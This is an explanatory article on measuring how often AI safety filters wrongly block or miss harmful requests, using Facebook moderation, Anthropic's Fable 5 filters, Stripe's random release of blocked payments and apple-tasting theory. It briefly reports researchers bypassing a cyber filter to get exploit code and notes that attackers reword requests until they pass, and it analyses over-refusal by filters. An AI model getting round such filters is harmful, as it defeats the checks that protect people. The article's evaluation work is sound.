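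Chen and colleagues then use these intervals to train a classifier that limits how much a wrong label can raise the error rate. Suppose the chance of a violation for some kind of prompt is known only to be between 10% and 60%. Compared with the best choice, calling all such prompts violations could add up to 80 percentage points to the error rate, while calling them harmless could add at most 20. Their method therefore labels these prompts harmless and gives them a training weight of 0.6, the difference between the two maximum increases.

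To test their approach, they used 10,459 approved home-loan applications with complete repayment records. They simulated ten bank officers with different decision rules, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. The officers also acted on a factor that was related to repayment but missing from the record. As this factor became more important, training on the bounds outperformed training only on accepted applicants by a wider margin. Training on the bounds also did better than the exact formula in simulations designed to meet the formula's extra condition, perhaps because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. Weighting accepted applicants by their recorded characteristics did about as well as ignoring the missing outcomes, as expected when officers act on something outside the record.

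### Either side of a threshold

A company with only one filter can still use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases that scored just below the filter's threshold with cases that scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the filter blocks the higher-scoring one.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers who kept the default settings. Above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it.

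The researchers took each user's first comment whose score was within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. They counted each user's comments over the following weeks and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for later comments in each thread.

The design is "fuzzy" because other systems sometimes removed comments below the threshold or left up comments above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted. For example, if the deletion rate jumps from 10% to 70% and users just above the threshold have 0.06 fewer violations afterwards, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.6, or 0.1 fewer violations. The estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted because they crossed the threshold.

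| Effect of deleting one comment | Later comments | Later comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Users without a recent violation, over 7 days | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| Users without a recent violation, over 28 days | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |
| Users with one recent violation, over 28 days | −9.8 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments | −13.2 | −0.95 |
| The same threads, excluding the deleted comment's author | −7.4 | −0.88 |

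Users without a recent violation who scored just below the deletion threshold made an average of 13 comments in the next week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them. Deletion roughly halved violations that week but also reduced commenting by about a third, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. Over 28 days, the reduction in commenting mostly disappeared, but the reduction in violations remained. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no significant effect in any group.

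The results apply only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen. The deletion results compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold. The researchers also counted violations by whether Facebook acted on a comment, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways Facebook didn't detect would appear to have improved.

The study measures how deleting a comment changes later behavior, which Facebook can observe whether or not it deletes the comment. It doesn't show whether the deleted comment would have led to violence. An AI company could use the same design to find out whether blocking a request makes people rephrase it, trigger the filter again or cancel their subscription. The company could also read the exchanges just below the threshold to estimate the violation rate just above it.

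Both uses depend on people being unable to control which side of the threshold their requests fall on, but attackers can reword a request until it passes. Using only each person's first request near the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments, would exclude most of these reworded requests.

### Claude Fable 5's changing filters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, handled it instead. This happened to most biology and chemistry requests, but the filters together were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

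That figure isn't comparable with a flag rate per request. If every session contains 20 requests and each affected session has one block, then blocks in 5% of sessions affect 0.25% of requests. The figure is also a poor guide to how often biologists are blocked, just as an overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how often chemists are refused.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Amazon researchers had bypassed the cyber filter and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a stricter cyber filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

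Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If the filter had caught the request, it would have sent it to a fallback model that could do the same work. The block would have been correct under the policy but might have prevented no harm. A filter that sends blocked requests to a weaker model prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model's answer would have caused.

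Later revisions made the filters looser:

| When | Change | Result Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and chemistry requests falling back | All filters together fire in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Stricter cyber filter | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases, with more false positives |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology rules and retrained filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
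| Release of Fable 5.1 | Looser cyber rules and a more precise filter | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |

### What an 85% cut reveals

Suppose the June biology filter would have blocked 130,000 requests in some month, and the August filter blocks 85% fewer in total. If the August filter blocks nothing that the June filter passed, Fable 5 now answers 110,500 of those requests, and 19,500 still fall back. If the August filter newly blocks 1,500 requests, Fable 5 instead answers 112,000 of the original 130,000, and 18,000 still fall back.

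Reviewers can judge the 110,500 requests together with Fable 5's full answers. If they read a random 5,000 and find that ten break the new rules, the estimated violation rate is 0.2%, or about 221 requests. Under the August rules, the other 110,279 would be over-refusals by the June filter. Between 84.8% and 99.8% of the June filter's blocks would then be wrong by policy label, depending on the 19,500 requests that remain unseen. The comparison reduces the uncertainty from 100 percentage points to 15, before sampling error.

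The comparison provides much less information about the August filter's recall. Among the requests that the June filter blocked, the August filter misses about 221 violations. It still blocks 19,500 of these requests, and anywhere from none to all of those could be violations, so its recall on the requests the June filter blocked is between 0 and 98.9%. The company can't apply the 0.2% violation rate to the 19,500, because the August filter blocks them for looking more dangerous than the rest. To find out how many are violations, reviewers would have to read those prompts and generate the missing Fable 5 answers in a closed system.

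The company still has few outcome labels, even for requests that now pass. If it hears of no harm from the 110,500 answers, and would have heard of every case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one harmful answer in 37,000. If it would have heard of only one case in ten, the limit is about one in 3,700, or about 30 harmful answers in total.

Anthropic said in August it had verified that the retrained filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful biology and for research with both harmful and harmless uses. The announcement gives no rate of missed harm for either the old filter or the retrained one. Without those rates, the 85% reduction in flags could reflect fewer false alarms, more missed harm, or both. Fewer false alarms are a plausible cause, since Anthropic says it wrote detailed exemptions for harmless uses and consulted experts inside and outside the company.

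The 85% figure has also had two meanings. In August, it was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* uses it for the reduction in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second meaning, the overall reduction could be much smaller than 85%. If 100,000 of the 130,000 blocked requests were elementary and the other 30,000 concerned professional research that the filter still blocks, 85,000 would now pass, an overall reduction of about 65%, and the outcomes of the remaining 45,000 would still be unseen.

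The 60% reduction in cyber interventions raises a different problem, because the rules changed along with the filter. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filter blocked, but it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. Suppose interventions fell from 100 to 40 per 1,000 sessions, and 25 of the 60 that disappeared were searches for vulnerabilities. Allowing those 25 would be a mistake under the old rules but would correct over-refusals under the new ones. To tell how much of the reduction came from a better filter rather than looser rules, the company would have to judge both filters' decisions against the same rules.

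### Vetted users

Anthropic also runs the same models with different filters at the same time. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some filters lifted, and later versions come in similar pairs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences program relaxes some filters for professional research and leaves the others in place.

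Benchmarks give the cleanest comparison between the paired models because both attempt the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1's filters sent some of its tasks to weaker Opus models, which probably lowered its score. Nobody is attacked when a model completes a benchmark task, so any block there is an over-refusal when judged by its outcome, even if the rules required it.

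The 5.1-point gap is smaller than the share of tasks that the filter blocked, because the weaker fallback model solves some of those tasks anyway. If Mythos 5.1 would solve 80% of the blocked tasks and the fallback model 50%, the filter must have blocked 17% of all tasks to produce that gap. If the fallback model would solve only 30%, the filter must have blocked about 10%. Small gaps may also be due to chance. On a science benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, but an earlier run of that benchmark had a standard error of about four points for each model.

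Anthropic could learn from vetted users' requests what professionals do with answers that the public can't get. Reviewers could find out which kinds of virology questions come up in ordinary vaccine work, and the company could use those questions as harmless examples when it retrains the public filter. Reviewers could also compare Mythos's answers with what an Opus model would have written, to measure how much help researchers lose because of the public filter.

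We can't use these requests to measure how much harm the public filter prevents. Access to Mythos depends on who the user is and what they plan to do, so the instrument's second condition fails. Suppose 10,000 members of the public ask how to make a virus infect cells more efficiently, and ten of them want to build a weapon. If the vetting works, none of the ten has access to Mythos. Even if vetted users asked the same question 10,000 times without a harmful outcome, Anthropic would still have no evidence about those ten. The vetted group may still have far more exchanges that break the public rules, because its members joined to do work those rules restrict.

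Anthropic may also be unable to read some of the most useful exchanges. Under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will keep the data on their own systems, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. A request can therefore pass the filter and get a full answer without Anthropic obtaining even a policy label. Anthropic did keep the transcripts of the contractor traffic on which its biology filters accidentally didn't run, so that traffic is easier to study in this respect.

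### Users who leave and return

Before-and-after comparisons avoid the problem of vetting, but the people sending requests may change along with the filter. Biologists who kept getting fallbacks in June may have stopped using Fable 5 and returned after August. Suppose they send 40,000 more harmless requests that the old filter would have blocked. Reviewers would then find 221 violations among 150,500 newly allowed requests, a rate of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. If the looser filter instead attracts people who send 300 more violations, the rate would be 0.47%. Neither rate applies to the requests that the June filter actually blocked.

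Other things changed besides the filters. By August, flagged biology requests were falling back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users lost less when a request fell back and may have had less reason to complain or rephrase. The original cyber filter ran for only about three days before the suspension, and many users were presumably trying out a new model during that period. Comparing that period with the weeks after July 1 would partly measure the difference between the first users and later ones.

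Anthropic says it retains requests for 30 days partly to find and reduce false positives. It can run both filters on the same stored requests to see which ones they treat differently, without differences between users affecting the comparison. This would miss questions that people never asked because they expected a fallback. Assigning users to filters at random would make the groups comparable from then on, but requests that every filter blocks would still never be released.

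## Releasing a random sample of blocked content

Under random release, a company lets through a random share of the content its filter would otherwise block. Even requests that every filter would block then have some chance of a full answer, so overlap holds even far above the threshold. The payments company Stripe adopted this design after its second fraud model did much worse than its first.

### From score to chargeback

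As Manapat describes it, Stripe's system handled each payment in six steps:

1. The model scored the payment for fraud risk.
2. The score determined the intended action, which was to block anything above 50.
3. The system looked up the release probability for that score. For payments it meant to allow anyway, this was 100%.
4. It drew a random number between 0 and 1 and let the payment through if the number was below the release probability.
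5. It logged the score, the release probability, the intended action and the actual action.
6. If the cardholder later disputed the payment as fraudulent, the card processor took the money back from the merchant. This reversal, called a chargeback, supplied the label.

In the simplest version, every payment above 50 has the same 5% chance of release. Manapat illustrates this with a million payments, using what the talk calls "fake numbers":

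| Score | Payments | Let through | Fraud among those let through | Estimated fraud in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is 0.80. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold gives a total of 90,000, so the model's recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or about 0.89. An analyst who forgot to scale up the released payments would count 4,000 frauds above the threshold out of 14,000 and put recall at about 0.29.

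The 0.89 describes the scoring rule. Merchants get slightly less protection, because the system deliberately lets through 4,000 of the 80,000 frauds the rule catches. It stops 76,000 of all 90,000 frauds, or about 84%.

Real fraud is much rarer than in Manapat's example, where it makes up 9% of payments. Stripe's *How we built it*, an article about its fraud product, puts it at around one payment in 1,000. If a filter blocked 1,100 of a million payments with 80% precision, a 5% release would let through only 55. The 95% margin of error on the precision would be about 11 percentage points, instead of about one point in Manapat's example. A large payments company can make up for this by collecting data on many more payments.

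### Why the weights work

Scaling up each released item by one divided by its release probability is called inverse-probability weighting. Let p be an item's release probability, with D = 1 for release and Y = 1 for harm as before. The estimate is

estimated harmful total = the sum of D × Y / p over all items.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A harmful item with a 5% chance of release adds 20 to the sum if it is released and nothing if it is blocked, so on average it adds 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is the correct count. In symbols, the expected value of D is p, so the expected value of D × Y / p is p × Y / p = Y. The expected sum over all items is therefore the true total.

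The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, though it may be far off in any one month. This holds even if high-scoring items are both more harmful and less likely to be released, because the weights correct for their lower chance of release. It also holds if something not in the record affects the harm, since only the random draw decides which items with the same release probability get through. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) likewise argues that when experimenters set the probabilities in an experiment on customers, they don't need to estimate them, and unobserved differences between customers can't bias the result.

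As with sampling for review, every item's probability of release must be known and above zero. If an item's probability is zero, the estimate leaves it out even if it is harmful. If the company thinks it is releasing 5% but a bug has halved the rate, the estimate will be half the true total.

Inverse-probability weighting can give badly wrong estimates when the decisions involved no chance. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) tested several estimators on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. In each trial, a model selected the 100 payments with the highest scores, and inverse-probability weighting was "a bad choice" for estimating fraud from them. The selection was not random, so there were no true release probabilities to use as weights.

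Different methods can also agree on a wrong estimate. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates a debt collector choosing how to contact borrowers. When hidden factors influenced those choices, several methods gave nearly the same score for a policy of visiting borrowers in person, and all of them were too low. Estimates from randomized decisions avoided this large error but were too imprecise to show which policy was best. The field-visit policy also ranked last on one measure of success and first on another that left out contact costs. Randomization can't resolve which measure to use, or whether an AI company should judge a filter by policy labels or outcome labels.

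### Lower release probabilities at higher scores

Releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments means releasing the same share of those with a score of 100 as of those the model is unsure about. Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those at 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A risk team might, for example, budget $10,000 a month for fraud losses from these releases, and most of it should go to the uncertain cases.

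A small version of Stripe's log shows how this works:

| Score | Release probability | Intended action | Actual action | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Allow | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 30% | Block | Block | Unseen | None |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Block | Allow | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |

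The payments above 50 with known outcomes have a total weight of 9. The fraudulent one has a weight of 5, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. All the fraud in the log has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%.

Small release probabilities create large weights, which make estimates unstable. A harmful item with release probability p adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total, which is 19 when p is 5% and 9,999 when p is one in 10,000. Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. The figures fluctuated because one released payment with a score of 100 could carry a weight of 10,000 and shift the results whenever it entered or left the window.

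Manapat says Stripe's method came from a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook, but doesn't name the paper. It was probably *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which proposes a way to handle large weights. The analyst sets a maximum weight, discards observations above it, and widens the interval by the most that the discarded observations could have contributed. The paper reports consistent results when the maximum is the fifth-largest weight in the data.

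Estimates from a random release can be uncertain because the sample is too small, in which case collecting more data will help. They can also be uncertain because the experiment rarely released some kinds of content, and then only changing the release probabilities will help. If a safety filter never releases the 500 highest-scoring items it blocks each month, the company can still only calculate worst-case bounds for those items.

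Unlike Stripe, insurers can sample the most suspicious cases most often. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the estimated chance of fraud. Insurers can safely investigate suspicious claims more often because an investigation doesn't let any fraud through. Reviewers can likewise read suspicious blocked prompts more often without releasing them. But releasing content has to follow Stripe's pattern, with lower probabilities for higher scores, because the highest-scoring items are the most likely to do damage.

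### Testing other filters on the same log

The log can also answer questions about filters that the company has never run. Without changing any of the payments in the small log, Manapat calculates how other thresholds would have performed:

| Block payments scoring above | Weight blocked | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
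| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Raising the threshold to 62 appears to stop the same fraud without blocking any legitimate payments. Four known outcomes are too few for choosing a threshold, but the same arithmetic works on millions. The log can also be used to test an entirely new model by having it score the old payments. Unlike contraction, random release can test a filter looser than the loosest one already in use, because some items above every threshold have known outcomes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) suggests using such a control group to find the threshold with the lowest total cost from fraud and wrongful blocks.

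An ordinary A/B test compares two filters on live traffic, but a company can compare any number of filters on one log, which makes it easy to pick one that did well by luck. If the log contains only five harmful items with equal weights, and the company tests 200 filters that each have an even chance of catching any one item, about six of the filters will catch all five. The company should check the filter it picks on later releases that it didn't use to pick it.

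A log also can't show how people would have reacted to a different filter. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* acknowledges this by asking how an advertising system would have performed if users and advertisers hadn't reacted to the change. Fraudsters who know a threshold has moved may try different payments, and people who expect fewer refusals may ask a chatbot questions they otherwise wouldn't ask.

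Stripe retrained its model on data that left out blocked payments and weighted the rest. Under the uniform 5% release, each released payment counted 20 times and every other payment in the data counted once. Manapat says the aim was to approximate the payments Stripe would see if it had no model.

In the earlier example of retraining, the filter scored 1,000 hospital-cleaning questions at 12% and blocked them all, although only 2% broke the rules. If the company released 5% of them, it would get about 50 labels in the first round. If one of those 50 questions broke the rules, the score would fall to 7%, halfway between 12% and 2%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the questions would start to pass. The result would depend on which questions happened to be released, but the score would fall below the threshold about 98% of the time.

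### A filter with 100 harmful items among 50,000 blocks

Suppose a safety filter blocks 50,000 requests in a month, and that answering 100 of them would lead to harm. The company releases each blocked request with 5% probability. For now, assume that it learns the outcome of every request it releases.

It will release about 2,500 requests, including about five harmful ones, and five harmful requests with a weight of 20 give an estimate of 100. The standard error of that estimate is

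√(100 × 0.95 / 0.05) = √1,900, or about 44.

In about one month out of eight, two or fewer harmful requests will get through, and the estimate will be 40 or less. About as often, eight or more will get through, and the estimate will be at least 160. Even when exactly five get through, the 95% interval for the true number runs from 34 to 230.

The same data give a very accurate estimate of over-refusal by outcome label. Around 2,495 of the 2,500 released requests lead to no harm, so the company estimates that 99.8% of its blocks were unnecessary. An error of 44 requests is large compared with the 100 harmful ones, at nearly half, but is only about 0.09% of the 50,000 blocks. The company can therefore be confident that between about 99.5% and 99.9% of blocked requests are harmless, and still have little idea whether its filter stops 50 or 200 harmful requests a month.

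Releasing more requests improves the estimate of harm only by letting more harm through:

| Release probability | Requests released | Harmful requests released | Standard error of the harmful total | Standard error of the harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1 | 99 | 0.20 points |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5 | 44 | 0.09 points |
| 20% | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 25,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.02 points |

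When the release probability is small, the standard error as a share of the harmful total is about one divided by the square root of the number of harmful requests released. To reduce the error to 10%, the company has to release about 100 harmful requests. It could spread these over 20 months at a 5% release probability, but that only delays the harm, and the filter and its users would probably change in the meantime.

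Releasing a smaller share of the higher-scoring requests reduces the harm but makes the estimate of the harmful total less precise. Suppose 40,000 of the blocked requests scored just above the threshold and include 20 of the harmful ones, while the other 10,000 scored higher and include 80. If the company releases 6% of the first group and 1% of the second, it still releases 2,500 requests, but on average only two of them are harmful instead of five. The standard error of the harmful total rises from 44 to 91, though the estimate of the harmless share is still accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. To measure harm well, the company would have to release more of the high-scoring requests, which are the ones it most wants to block.

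Bootstrapping, the usual way to calculate error bars, can fail when harm is this rare. In this method, which Manapat recommends, the analyst draws rows from the log at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. If only 20 of the month's blocked requests were harmful, a 5% release would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Every resample would then also contain none, so the bootstrap estimate would be zero harm with no uncertainty. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper limit in this case.

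Repeated requests are another problem, because the calculations assume independent draws. Manapat warns that payments often aren't independent, since a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. The solution is to make one draw for the whole payment session and allow or block everything in it. If each request gets its own draw, somebody who sends a chatbot the same blocked prompt 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer at least once, and a weight of 20 is wrong for that person. A single draw for each person fixes the weights but makes the totals less certain. If the 100 harmful requests came from ten people with ten requests each, the standard error of the harmful total would rise from 44 to 138.

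Releasing blocked content is worth considering only to learn what reviewers can't tell by reading it. A company that wants only policy labels can have reviewers read a random sample of blocks instead. Social media companies already send some removed posts to reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system in which a borderline post that a classifier has removed may still go to human review, depending on its type, views and score. Those criteria aren't random, but a company could easily add a random sample to the posts they select.

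### Learning what happened after release

Stripe learns about fraud because cardholders read their statements and want their money back. But Tax and colleagues warn that fraud labels can be late or incomplete. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, adds that a merchant may regard a charge as fraudulent even if it never turns out to be fraudulent. Still, a chargeback connects a particular loss to a particular payment, and it reaches the company that made the decision.

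AI companies have nothing like it. They learn that a released request led to harm only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the chatbot and tells them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this for each harmful release. If an average of five harmful requests are released each month, the company will hear of one every two months on average, and in about 61% of months it will hear of none. If it applies the usual weight of 20, its estimate of the harmful total will average 10 instead of 100. The company can't learn the 10% figure from the releases. If it knew it some other way, it could use a weight of 200, and its estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of 141.

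This weakens the estimate of over-refusal too. If the company releases 2,500 requests and hears of no harm, the rule of three implies that at most 0.12% of its blocked requests would lead to reported harm. If the company has a 10% chance of hearing about each case of harm, up to 1.2% of the blocked requests could be harmful, or 600 of the 50,000. If the chance is one in 1,000, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so every block could have been right. Random release can therefore show that most blocks were unnecessary by outcome label only if the company has reason to believe it would hear about a fair share of the harm.

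A company can observe what users do next on its service much more easily than what they do offline. After a release, the nurse may ask for the cleaning protocol as a checklist, while an attacker may ask how to grow more spores. These follow-up questions are evidence of intent, though they don't show what happens offline. The company couldn't get this evidence by generating the withheld answer in a closed system.

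Random release also lets the company measure how blocking affects users. The released and blocked groups differ only by chance before the company acts on their requests, and it can observe both groups afterward. If 12% of people in the released group stop using the service within a month, compared with 15% of the 47,500 who were blocked, blocking causes about three in every 100 to leave, with a 95% margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. This calculation assumes that each request comes from a different person. The comparison doesn't require any reports of harm, and unlike a regression discontinuity, it covers every score at which the company releases requests.

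### Published examples outside fraud

No AI provider appears to have published an account of releasing blocked content at random. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it described a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Those requests would be natural candidates for random release, but neither the announcement nor Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* mentions releasing any of them at random.

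The closest documented practice comes from social media. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, the company leaves up "a small subset" of content that breaks its rules for up to 28 days, then enforces the rules as usual. Meta uses the delay to compare content it has acted on with content it hasn't. An apparent older version of the page set the limit at seven days. Meta never delays enforcement for severe violations such as child exploitation imagery, so their release probability is zero and the holdouts provide no data on them.

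Meta doesn't give the subset's size on the page or say that it selects the subset at random, so outsiders can't tell whether inverse-probability weighting would apply. Meta can also take down a post after 28 days, but an AI company can't take back an answer that someone has read.

Facebook ran a related test in 2019, according to TIME's *Why Some People See More Disturbing Content on Facebook Than Others* (2021), which drew on leaked company documents. For roughly 2% of users, Facebook stopped demoting posts that were borderline or probably broke its rules. Demotion makes a post less visible without removing it. Every day, 11% of these users saw content marked as disturbing and 39% saw content that could be considered hateful, though Facebook's researchers cautioned that they were still settling the definitions. Facebook could count how many people saw such posts from its own logs, but the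 test did not measure whether anyone was harmed as a result.

Meta also estimates its enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put this at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Reviewers can produce a figure like this by rereading a random sample of decisions, without a holdout.

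## How much to release, and at what risk

A company that releases blocked content at random has to choose a release probability. If the probability is too low, the company learns almost nothing, and if it is too high, the company causes the harm its filter was supposed to prevent. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this choice since the early 1990s.

### The apple-tasting problem

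*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) describes a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only after accepting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. For a safety filter, each apple is a request, tasting it means releasing it, and a rotten apple is a request whose answer would lead to harm.

A learner that wrongly discards some kind of apple gets no feedback to correct it, like the filter that kept blocking hospital-cleaning questions. The remedy is to taste a random share p of the apples it would otherwise discard. Suppose that, with feedback on every apple, the learner would wrongly taste at most M₊ of T apples and wrongly discard at most M₋. Random tasting then adds at most about pT rotten apples. Each wrongful discard happens about 1/p times before a random tasting reveals it, so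 these mistakes come to about M₋/p. The two costs together are smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit this limit to Long and colleagues. For a million apples with M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the best p is 0.2%, which gives a limit of 4,010 mistakes. With full feedback, the limit would be 14.

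Some of these extra mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose one of the learner's candidate rules sorts every apple correctly. Raman and colleagues prove that, as T grows, the best learner's expected number of mistakes must then either stay constant, grow with √T, or grow in proportion to T. With full feedback, growth with √T never occurs.

An invented example shows where the square root comes from. A filter receives a million requests of 1,000 kinds, with 1,000 requests of each kind, and exactly one kind is harmless. If the company releases one request of each kind to find out which kind is harmless, it may release 999 harmful requests. If it blocks everything, it wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. Either way it can make about 1,000 mistakes, which is the square root of a million.

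Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 kinds is harmful. The company can release everything until an answer does harm, and then block that kind. It makes one mistake, so in this theory the problem is about as easy as possible. But if the harmful kind is help with making a nerve agent, one mistake could kill thousands of people.

Almost all earlier apple-tasting algorithms made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable one that doesn't. Its limit on mistakes is higher than theirs by a factor of about √log T, where T is the number of apples. For a million apples, that factor is a little under four. A fixed rule would also be risky for a safety filter, because an attacker who worked it out would know which requests would pass.

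In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees all the apples at the start and chooses the order in which it judges them. This adds another possible growth rate, no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. Choosing the order doesn't help much in the example with one harmless kind, since the company still can't tell which kind that is. A live filter usually can't choose the order, because users are waiting for an answer.

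### Releasing more at the start

An early mistake can be worth making if it improves many later decisions. In Wei's model of lending, a repaid loan gains 1 − c, a default loses c, and the lender values future gains slightly less than present ones. The best policy is to lend whenever the estimated repayment rate is above a cut-off, which starts below c and rises toward it as records accumulate. At first, the lender accepts some people on whom it expects to lose money, because they may be more likely to repay than it estimated.

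A simplified case shows how large a loss a company can reasonably risk in such a trial. Suppose the company thinks a certain kind of request is equally likely to be always harmless or always harmful. A harmless answer is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −L. Each later request counts for 1% less than the one before, so an endless series of harmless answers is worth 100. If the company releases one request as a test, it is equally likely to gain 100 or lose L, so the test is worthwhile if L is less than 100.

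*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the model to several kinds of applicant. The best policy uses a separate cut-off for each kind. Rare kinds justify less testing, because the lender has fewer future cases in which to use what it learns.

Once this lender stops accepting some kind of applicant, it gets no more labels for them and never starts again. Wei shows that if the lender instead cares only about its average gain over an unlimited future, it should keep the chance of acceptance above zero regardless of its past records, because a single loss has no effect on an average over infinitely many loans. This reasoning makes sense for small loans, but not for a loss that could end the business or kill people.

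Anthropic instead started with a strict biology filter for Fable 5 and loosened it later. It could do this because it had evidence that the lender in Wei's model lacks, including experts' advice on which uses were harmless.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* how a fixed threshold can remain too strict. They simulated a bank that makes money if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends to everyone above a set credit score, then fits a model to the repayment records and uses it to decide on later loans. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the later decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. More lenient initial cut-offs could lead to nearly the best possible decisions.

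They also prove that repeated retraining may not help. Suppose a filter starts out too strict and its learning method changes the rule only after finding an error in the training data. If the filter was right about every request it passed, the method finds no errors and the filter never loosens.

Their solution is to give every kind of case some chance of acceptance. They consider it unacceptable to give everyone a 50% chance, because a court would then release defendants by coin flip. A lender can instead accept everyone it expects to repay, plus either a small random share of the rest or every hundredth one. Wei objects that their method doesn't count the losses from collecting data this way.

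### How safety filters differ

Apple tasting assumes that a label follows every tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) state that the learner sees the true label immediately. A safety filter usually gets no label for content it releases, because the company seldom hears about harm. An algorithm that treated the lack of reports as proof that the content was harmless would start releasing far too much.

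The labels may also be inconsistent. The nurse and the attacker can send the same question about anthrax spores, so no rule based on the text can be right about both. Raman and colleagues allow for this by comparing the learner with the best available rule instead of a perfect one. For all but the simplest sets of rules, the number of unavoidable extra mistakes still grows at least as fast as √T.

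The severity of mistakes is a bigger problem. If a harmful release is L times as bad as a wrongful block, the best tasting rate in the earlier formula falls to √(M₋/(T × L)), and the second part of the limit rises to 2√(T × L × M₋), measured in wrongful blocks. With a million requests, M₋ = 4 and L = 1 million, the second part is 4 million, while blocking everything would cause at most 1 million wrongful blocks. Even ignoring M₊, random tasting gives a better guarantee than blocking everything only if L is below 62,500.

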